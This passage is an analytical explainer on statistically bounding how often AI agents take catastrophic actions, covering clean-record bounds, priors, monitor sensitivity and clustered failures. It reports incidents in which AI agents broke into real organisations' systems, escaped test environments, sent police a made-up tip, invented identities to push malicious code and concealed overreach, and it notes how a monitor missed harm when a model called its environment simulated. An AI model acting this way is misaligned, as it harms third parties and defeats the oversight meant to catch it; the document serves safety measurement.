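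If all 8,000 had turned out well, the bound would be about 3.8 in 10,000 irreversible actions. However, Anthropic classified the actions but not their outcomes. It also couldn't always tell whether the actions were real, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

With a million calls, the sampling error in the 0.8% is less than 0.02 percentage points. Misclassification could cause a much larger error. If Claude mislabelled one in 250 reversible actions as irreversible, about half of the 0.8% would be mistakes, and the bound per irreversible action would be about twice as high. The researchers checked the classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading customers' data themselves.

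A count of actions judged irreversible could also miss accidents, because the same misleading context that leads to a destructive action can make it look reversible. Claude might well have judged the bookshop's deletion reversible, since the instructions described it as routine work on a copy. The count could then leave out the worst event in the record.

Anthropic also couldn't group the sampled calls into sessions, because a customer's software sends calls to the API one at a time and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of them belong to the same piece of work. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate the rate per session. It also overrepresents deployments that make long series of calls, and it can't be used to detect harm that builds up over several calls that each look innocent.

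The last row of the table applies Anthropic's 0.8% to Copilot's tool calls. This gives about 6.2 million irreversible actions in the week and a limit of 4.8 in 10 million per irreversible action, which is 125 times the limit per tool call. The calculation is only an illustration because it mixes two providers' data. Software engineering made up about half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, while nearly all of Copilot's work is programming, so Copilot's true share of irreversible actions could be quite different. If it were 0.1%, the limit would be eight times higher, at 3.9 in a million.

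People also supervise much of this work. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A clean record from such traffic puts an upper bound on the failure rate of agents and their supervisors together. Agents might attempt destructive actions more often than this bound if people tend to stop them in time.

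Supervision also changes as people gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't simply stopped watching. But at OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of Codex users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026, by running many agents in parallel. One person probably can't follow that much work as closely as a single session, so the amount of unattended work can grow a lot.

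### Why volume alone never rules out the next failure

As the record grows, the limit on the rate keeps falling, but the agents' future work usually grows with it. After n clean sessions, the failure rate p is at most about 3/n. The expected number of failures in the next n sessions is therefore at most

n × p = n × 3/n = 3

Multiplying the limit on the failure rate, 3/n, by another n sessions always gives three failures. After 1,000 clean sessions, the limit for the next 1,000 is three, and after a clean week of Copilot traffic, the limit for the next week is also three. A clean year at the same traffic would contain about 700 million sessions and lower the limit on the rate to 4.3 in a billion, but the limit for the following year would still be three catastrophic actions.

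How useful this bound is depends on whose risk it is. If a week of everyone's traffic passes without a catastrophe, the limit on the rate is 2.2 in 10 million sessions. For a developer who runs 100 sessions a year, that means a risk of at most about 1 in 45,000 a year, provided her work resembles the average. A company that answers for all the sessions, or a government worried about a single very large accident, has to multiply the same rate by the whole traffic, which still gives a limit of three expected catastrophes for the next week.

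### The chance of a clean next period

A limit of three expected failures doesn't give the probability that the next period will be clean. That requires a prior distribution for the failure rate. With the uniform, or flat, prior, the answer follows from a thought experiment with random numbers:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and let it be the failure rate p.
2. Draw another one for each session, and let the session fail if its number is below p. Each session then fails with probability p, as it should.
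3. The first n sessions are clean exactly when p is the smallest of n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1).
4. By the same reasoning, the probability that m further sessions are clean as well is 1/(n + m + 1).
5. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next m sessions are clean, given that the first n were: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

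If the next period is as long as the record, m equals n and the chance that it is also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). This is 50.02% after 1,000 clean sessions, and even closer to one half after 13.5 million. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same even odds for a program about which an assessor knows nothing beforehand.

The flat prior is hard to defend for a rare event because it assigns a probability of only one in a million to the rate being below one in a million. Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior because it leads to the same conclusions whether the risk is expressed as a probability, as odds or on another scale. Its density at rate p is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it gives rates below one in a million about 640 times as much probability as the flat prior does.

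For small p, the chance of n clean sessions is about e^(−np), and the density is close to a constant times 1/√p. To average that chance over the prior, one integrates e^(−np)/√p over p. Substituting u = np takes a factor of 1/√n out of the integral and leaves a constant, so the average chance of n clean sessions shrinks as 1/√n. With the flat prior it shrinks as 1/n. Dividing the value for n + m sessions by the value for n gives the chance that the next m are clean:

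√(n/(n + m))

When m equals n, this is √(1/2), or about 0.71. So after a week with no catastrophic actions, the chance of at least one in the next week is about 29% under the Jeffreys prior. Under the flat prior, it is 50%. Neither figure would change if both weeks had a thousand times as many sessions.

Both priors rule out a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose someone instead gives a 10% probability to the agent being unable to cause a catastrophe, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all rates. After 13.5 million clean sessions, this person should be more than 99.9999% sure that the rate is zero, and should expect the next week to be clean. But nearly all of that confidence depends on the 10% assigned to zero beforehand. Assuming a rate of zero for deletions is reasonable for an agent that can only read a database, because its permissions rule them out. An agent with a terminal and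 the password to a live system can delete the data, so its rate may be extremely low, but there is little reason to think it is zero. Strong prior evidence for an extremely low rate would also make a clean week much more likely, but that evidence can't come from the session count.

### What growing traffic does

The chance of a clean next period depends on how large that period is compared with the whole record so far.

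| Sessions in the next period, relative to the whole clean record | Upper limit on expected failures | Chance of a clean period, flat prior | Chance of a clean period, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3 | 91% | 95% |
| Half | 1.5 | 67% | 82% |
| Equal | 3 | 50% | 71% |
| Twice | 6 | 33% | 58% |
| Five times | 15 | 17% | 41% |

If traffic is steady, each new week is a smaller fraction of the record, so the chance that it will be clean rises with each clean week. Under the flat prior, that chance reaches 95% after 19 clean weeks. Under the Jeffreys prior, it takes a little over nine. The same ratios apply to longer periods, so 95% confidence in a clean year would take 19 clean years under the flat prior, or a little over nine under the Jeffreys prior.

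Traffic has been growing. The two figures for Codex imply that its weekly users doubled about every eight weeks between March and June, and Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and the middle of February. When traffic doubles every period, each period contains about as many sessions as all earlier periods combined. For example, periods of 1, 2 and 4 million sessions add up to 7 million, and the next period brings 8 million. The limit for the next period therefore stays at about three failures, and the chance that it will be clean stays at 50% or 71%, no matter how many clean periods came before.

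Growth in traffic tightens the limit per session sooner. Suppose Copilot's traffic doubled every eight weeks from its June level, as the number of Codex users did. It would then reach 3 billion sessions, enough for a limit of one in a billion, in about 35 weeks instead of 4.3 years. But by then it would be running about 270 million sessions a week, twenty times as many as in June. At that traffic, a rate of one in a billion would mean about one catastrophic action every four weeks, compared with fewer than one a year at the June level.

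## What have developers found when they searched their own records?

The bounds for Copilot's traffic assume that someone searched every session and would have recognised a catastrophic action. Microsoft's usage records can't be searched this way, but AI developers keep full transcripts of their own tests and internal work, including the commands and their results. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published what they found in their transcripts.

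### Anthropic's searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done something similar. It looked at cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Some of the practice networks had an internet connection, though none should have.

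Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. They involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. Anthropic could contact only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The incidents might have stayed unknown without the search, unlike car crashes, which usually come to light whether or not the company looks for them.

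Anthropic found all three within a day of starting, but it missed a fourth. It had used an AI agent to search the many transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), they included another break-in, in a single run from January, although Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April when it reported on them in July.

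Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These transcripts included all the work of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. Anthropic first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

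That did not rule out milder cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several, including some in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers them much less serious than the break-ins and reports minimal real-world impact. All four break-ins were harmful, but only some of the runs included a destructive action, such as deleting a user's account.

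### Why the rates differ by a factor of thousands

The same few incidents give very different rates, depending on which transcripts go into the denominator.

| Denominator | Size | Incidents found | Incidents per million | Upper 95% limit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluation runs with possible internet access (July search) | 141,006 | 3 | 21 | 55 |
| Transcripts flagged by the first pass of the wider scan | 9.2 million | 4 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
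| All transcripts in the wider scan | 481 million | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.019 |

The first rate is about 2,600 times the last. Counting runs instead of incidents raises the ratio to about 2,900, with 43 per million in the July search and 0.015 per million in the wider scan, assuming one transcript per run. The upper limits assume the searches missed nothing and the incidents were independent, but all four incidents came from misconfigured exercises built by the same outside partner.

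Each rate answers a different question. The first describes how often Claude broke into real systems when it had instructions to attack a target and a possible route to the internet. The last describes how often this happened across a huge mixture of tests and training, most of which showed no sign of internet access. The overall rate is the product of two others:

failure rate = rate of dangerous situations × probability of harm in such a situation

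Adding hundreds of millions of transcripts without a route to outside systems lowers the first factor and gives no information about the second. Anthropic measured something closer to the second by simulating the situation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs. Anthropic warns that this rate is probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester tried to provoke such actions. A tenth of that rate would still be nearly 2,000 times the July rate per run.

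Neither search shows how often Claude breaks into systems in customers' everyday work. In the cybersecurity evaluations, the models had instructions to attack and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible, but it doesn't say whether the 481 million transcripts include customers' sessions.

An analyst could also exclude the cybersecurity evaluations and treat the rest of the wider scan as a clean record. If those evaluations were only a small part of the total, the zero-event bound for the rest would be about 6 in a billion, but the analyst would have chosen the population after seeing where the incidents occurred. The bound would also leave out most destructive actions other than break-ins through the internet, because the first pass looked only for signs of internet access. It could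 have skipped a transcript in which Claude emptied a database on its own machine, for example.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI has a language model monitor the coding agents its staff use. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) reports on five months of monitoring, which covered tens of millions of trajectories, each a complete record of an agent's work. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

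"Tens of millions" is too vague for an exact bound, so the table uses two assumed totals.

| Assumed number of trajectories | Upper 95% limit on the rate of highest-level events | Moderate alerts per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 100 |
| 50 million | 0.6 in 10 million | 20 |

With 1,000 alerts, chance alone would move the moderate rate by only about 6% either way, while the unknown denominator could change it by a factor of five. The rate of actual misbehaviour could also be lower than the alert rate, because alerts aren't confirmed failures, or higher if the monitor missed many cases.

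The monitor looked for misalignment, meaning agents working against what their users or developers want. OpenAI said it had detected no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. But an agent can destroy just as much data by mistake. The bookshop's agent believed it was deleting test entries from a copy, so a misalignment monitor would probably not have given that session its highest rating. A bound on highest-level alerts is therefore not a bound on catastrophic actions, which can also result from mistakes.

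The monitor covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. Leaving out so little traffic hardly changes the sample size n, but those setups could account for a large share of the failures if they were much riskier than standard ones. The Hugging Face incident occurred in a test environment, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's clean result, which covers staff's coding work.

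### Incidents without a denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach and deceptiveness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness as what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The bookshop's accident would not qualify, because the agent didn't know it was working on the live database.

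Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and it kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 cases come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from a post by OpenAI. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. A company that publishes more detail about its models' misbehaviour will have more entries in the collection, so these counts don't show how often one company's agents misbehave compared with another's.

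The collection doesn't include the total number of sessions that the 44 incidents came from, so readers can't use it to calculate a rate. The rate would be 44 per million if there were a million sessions, and a thousand times lower if there were a billion. Knowing the number of sessions would still not be enough, because METR included only the 18 most interesting cheating attempts from its tests. A rate for those tests would require the total number of cheating attempts, divided by the number of test runs.

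METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. The total may not include recent incidents. In August, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still put it at 44. According to the article, METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically.

In an August note, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The note did not give the number of runs, so the 3/n upper bound cannot be calculated from it.

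An incident collection is still valuable because it proves that the listed kinds of failure happen and provides real examples for testing a monitor.

### Correcting the bound for missed failures

When a search can miss failures, the bound needs a correction for detection sensitivity, the probability that the search finds a failure that occurred. Let s be this sensitivity and p the failure rate per session. The probability that a session contains a failure *and* the search finds it is then p × s. The derivation of the rule of three works as before, with p × s in place of p:

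1. (1 − p × s)ⁿ = 0.05
2. p × s ≈ 3/n
3. p ≈ 3/(n × s)

A search that finds half of all failures therefore doubles the bound. For a week of Copilot traffic with no failures found, the bound would rise from 2.2 to 4.4 in 10 million sessions. If the search found only a tenth of failures, the bound would be 22 in 10 million.

Searching n sessions with sensitivity s gives the same bound as searching n × s sessions perfectly. For example, searching 500 million sessions with a sensitivity of 1% gives the same bound as searching 5 million perfectly. Raising sensitivity from 10% to 90% tightens the bound as much as making the record nine times as long.

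The same correction works when the search finds failures. The upper limit on the expected number of detected failures replaces the 3 in the formula. If the search detected one failure, that limit is 4.7. This assumes people have checked the alerts, since false alarms would inflate the count.

A search's sensitivity depends on whether it includes the right sessions and whether it recognises failures in them. Anthropic's first search reviewed 141,006 runs and found three of the four incidents now known. The fourth was not in those runs. The wider scan could find an incident only if it was among the 481 million transcripts, the first pass flagged it, and Claude recognised it. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the scan's sensitivity would be 73%.

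Detection can also take a long time. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July, during an evaluation. The police department marked it as spam, and Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The January break-in was not discovered until August. The latest part of a record may therefore look clean only because nobody has found its failures yet. If every failure took two months to surface, a clean year would contain only ten months of evidence, and at steady traffic the bound would be 3.6/n instead of 3/n.

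### Measuring sensitivity with planted failures

A developer can't calculate sensitivity from the search results alone, because the missed failures aren't in them. One solution is to plant artificial failures in the record and see how many the search finds. If each has a probability s of being found, independently of the others, the probability of finding all m of them is sᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest sensitivity compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect score:

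s = 0.05^(1/m)

Catching all 20 of 20 planted failures is evidence only that a search's sensitivity is at least about 86%. This figure comes from applying the zero-event bound for 20 trials, 14%, to misses. If the search missed one of the 20, the lower limit would fall to 78%.

| Planted failures, all found | Lower 95% limit on sensitivity | Corrected bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 6.3/n |
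| 20 | 86% | 3.5/n |
| 59 | 95% | 3.2/n |
| 299 | 99% | 3.0/n |

The corrected bounds combine two limits, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so their overall confidence is guaranteed to be at least 90%, not 95%. To guarantee at least 95%, the analyst can calculate both limits at 97.5% confidence. The 3 in the formula then becomes 3.7, the lower limit on sensitivity from detecting 20 out of 20 cases becomes 83%, and the bound becomes 4.4/n.

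The first row of the table applies roughly to Anthropic's wider scan, which found all four of the known incidents used as test cases. That result alone supports a sensitivity of at least 47%. At 47%, the upper limit for the 481 million transcripts rises from 19 to 40 incidents per billion. Even 47% may be too high, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan.

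Planting more than a few dozen failures hardly improves the bound. Increasing the number from 20 to 299 lowers the bound only from 3.5/n to 3.0/n. The bound can be wrong by much more than that if the planted failures are easier to find than real ones.

### Why real failures may be harder to find

Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the three incidents from July. This monitor reads transcripts after the work is done and looks mainly for catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also intends it to catch unusually reckless actions. It would have flagged two of the incidents and probably missed the third, in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly and mistakenly wrote that its environment was a simulation. This reasoning made the model's harmful actions look harmless to the monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was in the transcript and about 50% when Anthropic removed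 it.

Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed one of the two incidents it caught if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

Two out of three is a sensitivity of 67%, but with so few cases the lower 95% limit is only 14%. At that sensitivity, the bound would be about 22/n, more than six times the bound supported by 20 planted failures. The three incidents are a small and unusual sample, so 14% is a poor estimate of how well the monitor works in general, but it shows how little a developer can conclude from the real cases available so far.

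Testers who plant a failure may make it too obvious because they know it is there. To imitate the bookshop's accident, a tester would have to write a session in which every step, including the agent's explanation, looks like routine cleaning. The only clue might be a database address in a settings file. A planted session in which the agent announces that it will destroy the customer records would be much easier to catch.

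Testers can also plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no intended solution within its limits. Anthropic has since built monitors that block actions as they happen. These reliably catch the known incidents, but that is weaker evidence than catching a failure nobody had described beforehand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. This increases the number of sessions searched, but the monitoring's sensitivity in those sessions still has to be measured.

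OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, along with other behaviour they had not reported. Checking the monitor against real cases avoids the problem of artificial failures, but employees report only what they notice. If the monitor misses the same failures that people miss, their agreement makes it look more sensitive than it is.

Planted failures can also be harder to find than real ones. A specialist who knows the monitor's weaknesses could design failures to exploit them, whereas an agent that deletes a live database by mistake may do nothing to hide it. People outside the search can help find large, obvious losses. The bookshop would soon discover its customer records were gone, even if its monitor had classified the session as routine.

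## How much do failures that cluster in a few deployments weaken the bound?

Even after correcting for missed failures, the bound assumes that sessions are independent. But two sessions in the same deployment share permissions, tools, instructions and data, so whatever makes one dangerous probably makes the other dangerous too.

The bookshop's agent emptied the live database because a settings file contained the wrong address. Suppose a second shop uses the same agent for the same clean-up job, but with the right address in its settings file. The agent could do the job there a million times without touching live data. Those sessions would be excellent evidence about the second shop but poor evidence about the first, because they all relied on the same correct file.

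Clustering, the tendency of failures to occur together because they share a cause, makes it easier to get a clean record by luck. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails on average. If the runs are independent, a series of 1,000 has a 37% chance of having no failures. Suppose instead that all 1,000 runs depend on a single setting, which has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the setting is wrong, every run fails, and none fail otherwise. The average failure rate is the same, but the chance of a clean series is now 99.9%.

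If each of N agents fails with probability F, the chance that at least one fails is between F and N × F, capped at 100%, however their failures are correlated (Bouke, 2026, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*). With 1,000 runs and a failure rate of one in 1,000, the range is 0.1% to 100%. If the runs fail independently, the chance is 63%.

### The design effect

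Statisticians measure clustering with the intraclass correlation, a number from 0 to 1 that says how alike the outcomes within one cluster are. At 0, two tasks in the same deployment are no more alike than two tasks in different ones. At 1, all tasks in a deployment have the same outcome. Formally, it is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the intraclass correlation, σ_b² is the variance between clusters and σ_w² is the variance within them. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use it to measure how consistently agents answer test questions. Each question is a cluster, and the tasks in it are repeated runs on that question. They also give the variance of an average over clusters, which leads to the correction in a few steps. For D clusters of m tasks each:

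1. The variance of the average is σ_b²/D + σ_w²/(D × m).
2. If σ² is the total variance, then σ_b² = ρσ² and σ_w² = (1 − ρ)σ².
3. Substituting these gives σ²/(D × m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the tasks were independent, the variance would be σ²/(D × m). Clustering multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would give the same variance.

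Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. With a million tasks in one deployment and a correlation of 0.001, the design effect is about 1,000, so the million tasks provide about as much information on other deployments as 1,000 independent ones. Running more tasks there hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed D/ρ, the number of deployments divided by the correlation.

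Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations far above 0.001. They ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. For OpenAI's GPT-5 with web search, the correlation on the 53 easiest questions was 0.774. This gives a design effect of about 50, so the 3,392 runs provide about as much evidence about other questions of this kind as 68 independent runs. For the older GPT-4o on the 26 hardest questions, the correlation was 0.304, and the 1,664 runs are equivalent to about 83 independent ones. These correlations are for right and wrong answers, and those for rare destructive actions could be quite different.

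The same formula shows how to divide a fixed number of runs among questions. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, 400 runs on 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 questions.

Tool calls within a session are even more closely linked than sessions within a deployment. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on safeguards for agents, that each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, which violates the independence that standard bounds require. They suggest methods that tolerate some dependence but sometimes give wider intervals, and nobody has yet fully adapted these methods to agents. The limit of 3.9 in a billion per tool call for the Copilot week is therefore harder to defend than the limit per session.

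### A model with hazardous deployments

The intraclass correlation for catastrophic actions is unknown, but we can use a simple model to see what determines it. Suppose a fraction q of deployments is hazardous. Each session in a hazardous deployment fails with probability h, and sessions elsewhere never fail. The overall failure rate is then p = q × h.

Take two sessions from the same deployment. If the first one failed, the deployment must be hazardous, so the second fails with probability h instead of p. For outcomes that are either failure or success, the intraclass correlation is that increase, divided by the largest increase possible:

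ρ = (h − p) / (1 − p)

When hazardous deployments are rare, p is tiny compared with h, and the correlation is about h.

The bound comes from the probability that D deployments with m sessions each all have clean records:

1. One deployment has a clean record with probability 1 − q + q(1 − h)ᵐ. Either it is not hazardous, or it is hazardous and got through m sessions by luck.
2. If m is many times larger than 1/h, such luck is practically impossible, and the probability is about 1 − q.
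3. For D deployments, it is (1 − q)ᴰ. Setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/D, which is the rule of three for deployments.
4. The overall failure rate is therefore at most about 3h/D.

Once each deployment has run long enough to reveal any hazard it has, running more sessions there does not tighten the bound.

Suppose the 13.5 million sessions of the Copilot week came from 1,000 deployments with 13,500 sessions each, and that h is 1%. A week with no failures would then show that at most 0.3% of deployments are hazardous and that the overall failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000. This bound is about 136 times looser than the 2.2 in 10 million from the rule of three, because the design effect of 1 + 13,499 × 0.01, or about 136, reduces the effective sample size to about 99,000.

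The next table repeats the calculation for other values of h. It uses the full formula from step 1, because the shortcut in step 2 fails when h is very small.

| Failure rate per session in a hazardous deployment (h) | Upper 95% limit on the share of hazardous deployments | Upper 95% limit on the overall rate per million sessions | Times looser than the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 22% | 0.22 | 1.0 |
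| 1 in 10,000 | 0.40% | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.30% | 30 | 135 |
| 10% | 0.30% | 300 | 1,350 |
| 100% | 0.30% | 3,000 | 13,500 |

For h = 1%, the full formula makes the bound 135 times looser, and the design effect is 136. The two differ more, proportionally, when a hazardous deployment could easily have shown no failures. For h = 1 in 10,000, the design effect is 2.35, but the bound is only 1.8 times looser, so correcting with the design effect is cautious in this model.

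Spreading the same number of sessions over more deployments tightens the bound. With 100,000 deployments of 135 sessions each and h at 1%, the bound would be 4.0 in 10 million, about 75 times tighter than with 1,000 deployments.

The figure of 1,000 deployments is an assumption, and Copilot may have far more. If each of the 3.2 million users in the sample had their own deployment, with about four sessions a week, the design effect at h = 1% would be 1.03. Even if every session in a hazardous deployment failed, the bound would be only about four times looser. But colleagues at one company may share tools and settings, and one faulty extension could affect thousands of users. The relevant deployments are those that could go wrong separately, and they are much harder to count than users.

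### Why a clean record can't reveal h

The bound depends heavily on h, the rate at which sessions fail in a hazardous deployment. We can't estimate h from a clean record, because we would need to know that a deployment is hazardous, and in this model only a failure would show that.

In the illustration with 1,000 deployments, if 0.3% of deployments are hazardous, a clean week has a 5% probability whether h is 1% or 50%. The record is equally compatible with both values, although the overall failure rate is 50 times higher when h is 50%. Calculating the intraclass correlation from the record doesn't help either, because when every outcome is the same, the variances between and within deployments are both zero and the formula gives 0/0.

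An analyst who makes no assumption about h must allow for the worst case, in which every session in a hazardous deployment fails. The bound is then 3/D, which is 3 in 1,000 for 1,000 deployments, whether each deployment ran one session or 13,500.

### How often do agents fail in hazardous settings?

Testers can get an idea of h by creating hazards on purpose. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) does this with BACKDROP, a benchmark that gives agents the same task in an ordinary environment and in versions with added hazards. The agents work in nine simulated apps, so nobody suffers real losses. In the version with a "boundary" hazard, the agent reads text that includes a request for a change in an app that the user's task doesn't involve, and nothing blocks the change.

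A program then checks the final databases and the log of the agent's actions for collateral damage, meaning an irreversible effect outside the scope of the task. Averaged over 16 models, this occurred in 1.5% of ordinary runs and 25.2% of runs with the boundary hazard, about 17 times as often. The other three hazards raised the rate much less, to 5.9% when someone had planted instructions in a record, 3.5% when a tool returned an unclear error, and 1.9% when another person asked the agent to change the user's request. With all four hazards together, the rate was 20.0%.

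If 25.2% were the right value of h for the 1,000 deployments in the illustration, the bound would be about 8 in 10,000, roughly 3,400 times the rule-of-three bound. But much of this collateral damage would fall below any reasonable threshold for a catastrophe. Lia and Dipta also designed the hazards, and in most scenarios they told the agent to read the user's messages so that it would be likely to come across the hazards. Small design choices affected the results. For example, instructions planted in an email made agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they had otherwise solved, compared with 24.3% for instructions planted in a text message. The benchmark also doesn't measure q, the share of real deployments that contain such a hazard.

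Lia and Dipta account for clustering in their error margins. Their 202,290 runs come from only 618 tasks, so they estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole tasks, keeping the versions of each task together. This works well when there are failures to resample. If there were no failures, every set would also have none, and the margin of error would be zero.

The rates were higher in Anthropic's simulation of the Claude Mythos 5 break-in. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

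These tests suggest that 1% may be a low value for h in a badly hazardous deployment. Yet only 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search led to a known break-in, so possible internet access was rarely enough to cause harm. An analyst who counts every run with possible internet access as hazardous gets a large q and a very small h, while a stricter definition gives a smaller q and a larger h. Real deployments probably have a range of failure rates, but the model uses only two.

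Public incidents also suggest that the setting matters. Bouke examined 22 reports of agents exceeding their limits and found that the environment allowed the out-of-scope effect in 20 of them. The sample may exaggerate this, because blocked attempts are less likely to become public incidents. Bouke also calculated from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Failures can therefore cluster by task as well as by deployment.

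### When the rule of three still holds

If an analyst samples sessions at random from the whole population a claim covers, clustering doesn't weaken the rule of three's bound on the average failure rate.

Suppose only one deployment in 10,000 has any failures, 1% of its sessions fail, and all deployments are equally busy. Each session drawn at random from the whole population then has a one in a million chance, p, of being a failure, regardless of which deployments the earlier draws came from. The probability that n such draws are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the derivation of the rule of three. The design effect applies when someone samples many sessions from each of a limited number of deployments.

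A random sample of sessions from the Copilot week would therefore support the ideal limit of 2.2 in 10 million despite clustering. If Microsoft instead chose users at random and kept all their sessions, each user would form a cluster of about four sessions, which would weaken the bound only slightly.

The rule of three also works for the 1,000 deployments in the illustration if the claim concerns only those deployments, each keeps its share of the traffic, and nothing in them changes. A deployment with a 1% failure rate would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁹ chance of completing 13,500 clean sessions, so it is practically certain that none of the 1,000 is that hazardous. The bound becomes 136 times weaker when the claim extends to other deployments, because the 1,000 are then only a sample of what those might be like.

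AI companies usually want a bound that also covers deployments outside the record. A developer's own staff and test environments are not a random sample of its customers' deployments, and new customers connect agents to databases and payment systems that were not in the record. For a bound that covers these customers, the number of different deployments in the record matters more than the number of sessions.

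### Average risk and individual risk

Even a valid limit on the average risk can understate one person's risk. For a developer who runs 100 sessions a year, the Copilot limit means an annual risk of about 1 in 45,000 only if everyone's risk is equal. The average would be the same if one developer in 45,000 worked in a deployment where 1% of sessions fail and all the others faced no risk. Each developer in such a deployment would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic action within a year, and Microsoft's sample of 3.2 million users would include about 70 of them.

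A developer can't tell from the overall record which group she is in. Her own record helps only a little, because 100 clean sessions limit her failure rate to 3%, and a developer in a hazardous deployment would still have a 37% chance of a clean year. She would learn more by checking what the agent has permission to delete.

The average is still useful to an insurer that covers all the developers, since the expected number of claims is the same in both cases. The number will vary more from year to year if a few hazardous deployments can each produce several claims.

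### One evaluation, many failures

Clustering also makes it harder to interpret records with failures, because an analyst has to decide what counts as one event. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

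Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of all runs, but in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the average depends largely on which models AISI tested and how often.

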